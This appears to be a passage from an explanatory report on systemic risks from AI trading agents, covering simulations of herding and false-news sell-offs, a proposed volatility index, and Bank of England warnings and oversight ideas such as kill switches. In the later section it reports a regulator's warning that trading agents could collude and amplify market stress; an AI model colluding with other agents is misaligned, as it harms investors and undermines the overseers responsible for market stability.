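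The effective number of independent opinions, 2.0, depends heavily on the assumption that 40% of the variance in opinions is personal. The formula would give 1.5 if that share were 20%, and about 12 if it were 90%. Kohli treats both shares as possible in other simulations. The correlation of 0.48 comes from Ross and colleagues, so the two studies aren't independent evidence that models produce similar opinions.

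### Shared beliefs and shared rules

Kohli's simulation can also show the effect of false news when clients use models from several companies, which Ross and colleagues did not test. For five days, Kohli made agents too pessimistic about shares, as a false report or corrupted data might.

| Whose agents receive the false news | Largest fall it causes |
|---|---|
| Every company's, at today's market shares | 1.22% |
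| Every company's, with ten equal companies | 1.28% |
| One company's, with 80% of clients | 1.05% |
| One company's, with 40% of clients | 0.67% |
| One company's, with 10% of clients | 0.19% |

Using models from many companies greatly limits the damage from a falsehood that affects only one company's model, but makes almost no difference when the falsehood affects every model, as the false comments did in Ross and colleagues' experiment. Even when every agent was misled, the combined remedies roughly halved the resulting fall.

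The two studies are therefore compatible. In Ross and colleagues' markets, shared beliefs helped when they were true and did great harm when they were false. The sell-offs in Kohli's simulation happen even though every agent has correctly measured a real rise in volatility, because they all follow similar rules for responding to it. A company that wants to protect its clients from one supplier's errors should use several suppliers, but it also has to check that its agents won't all sell at the same signal.

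This qualifies Nagaraj and Lee's advice to limit dependence on any single foundation model before anything goes wrong. That would help with a flaw in one widely used model, but it would do little about a sell-off caused by shared safety rules, which could happen even if every adviser used a different model.

Kohli generated 240 simulated markets with different settings and tried to predict extreme falls in the second half of each from data on the first half. The concentration of AI companies did not predict these falls. An index combining swings in advisers' total trading with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the differences between markets. A regulator could calculate it from totals, without seeing any client's trades. Watching volatility alone would not be enough, because even when advisers managed 15% of the market, they raised its ordinary volatility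 only from 19.5% to 19.7%. The index has not been tested on real data.

### The Bank of England's position

Regulators have begun to treat this as a systemic problem. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same triggers. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, and doubted that people could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

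The Bank had long said that its existing rules were enough to deal with AI. The Reuters journalist Phoebe Seers (2026) saw the speech as a possible shift towards AI-specific rules.

Breeden asked whether, to prepare for cyber attacks, important firms should have completely separate back-up systems, and whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption.

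In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Two weeks later, the committee said in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them, and that shared technologies and providers were deepening connections across the financial system. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also warned that widespread use of agents could make deposits and investments move faster, even if each agent did what its owner intended. For example, thousands of agents might move their clients' savings out of the same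 bank within minutes of a worrying report. Each client would be safer, but the bank could run out of cash before anyone could respond.

The committee thinks agents are still used only to a limited extent in the most important financial functions, and it wants safeguards to grow as agents gain more authority. Business Quarter reports the results of an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% let agents act within set restrictions, 22% gave them conditional autonomy, and only 2% gave them broad autonomy.

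The Bank is also running simulations in Project Logos, with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The partners use language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Such a market could let models from several companies trade with one another and decide for themselves when to sell, which neither study tested.
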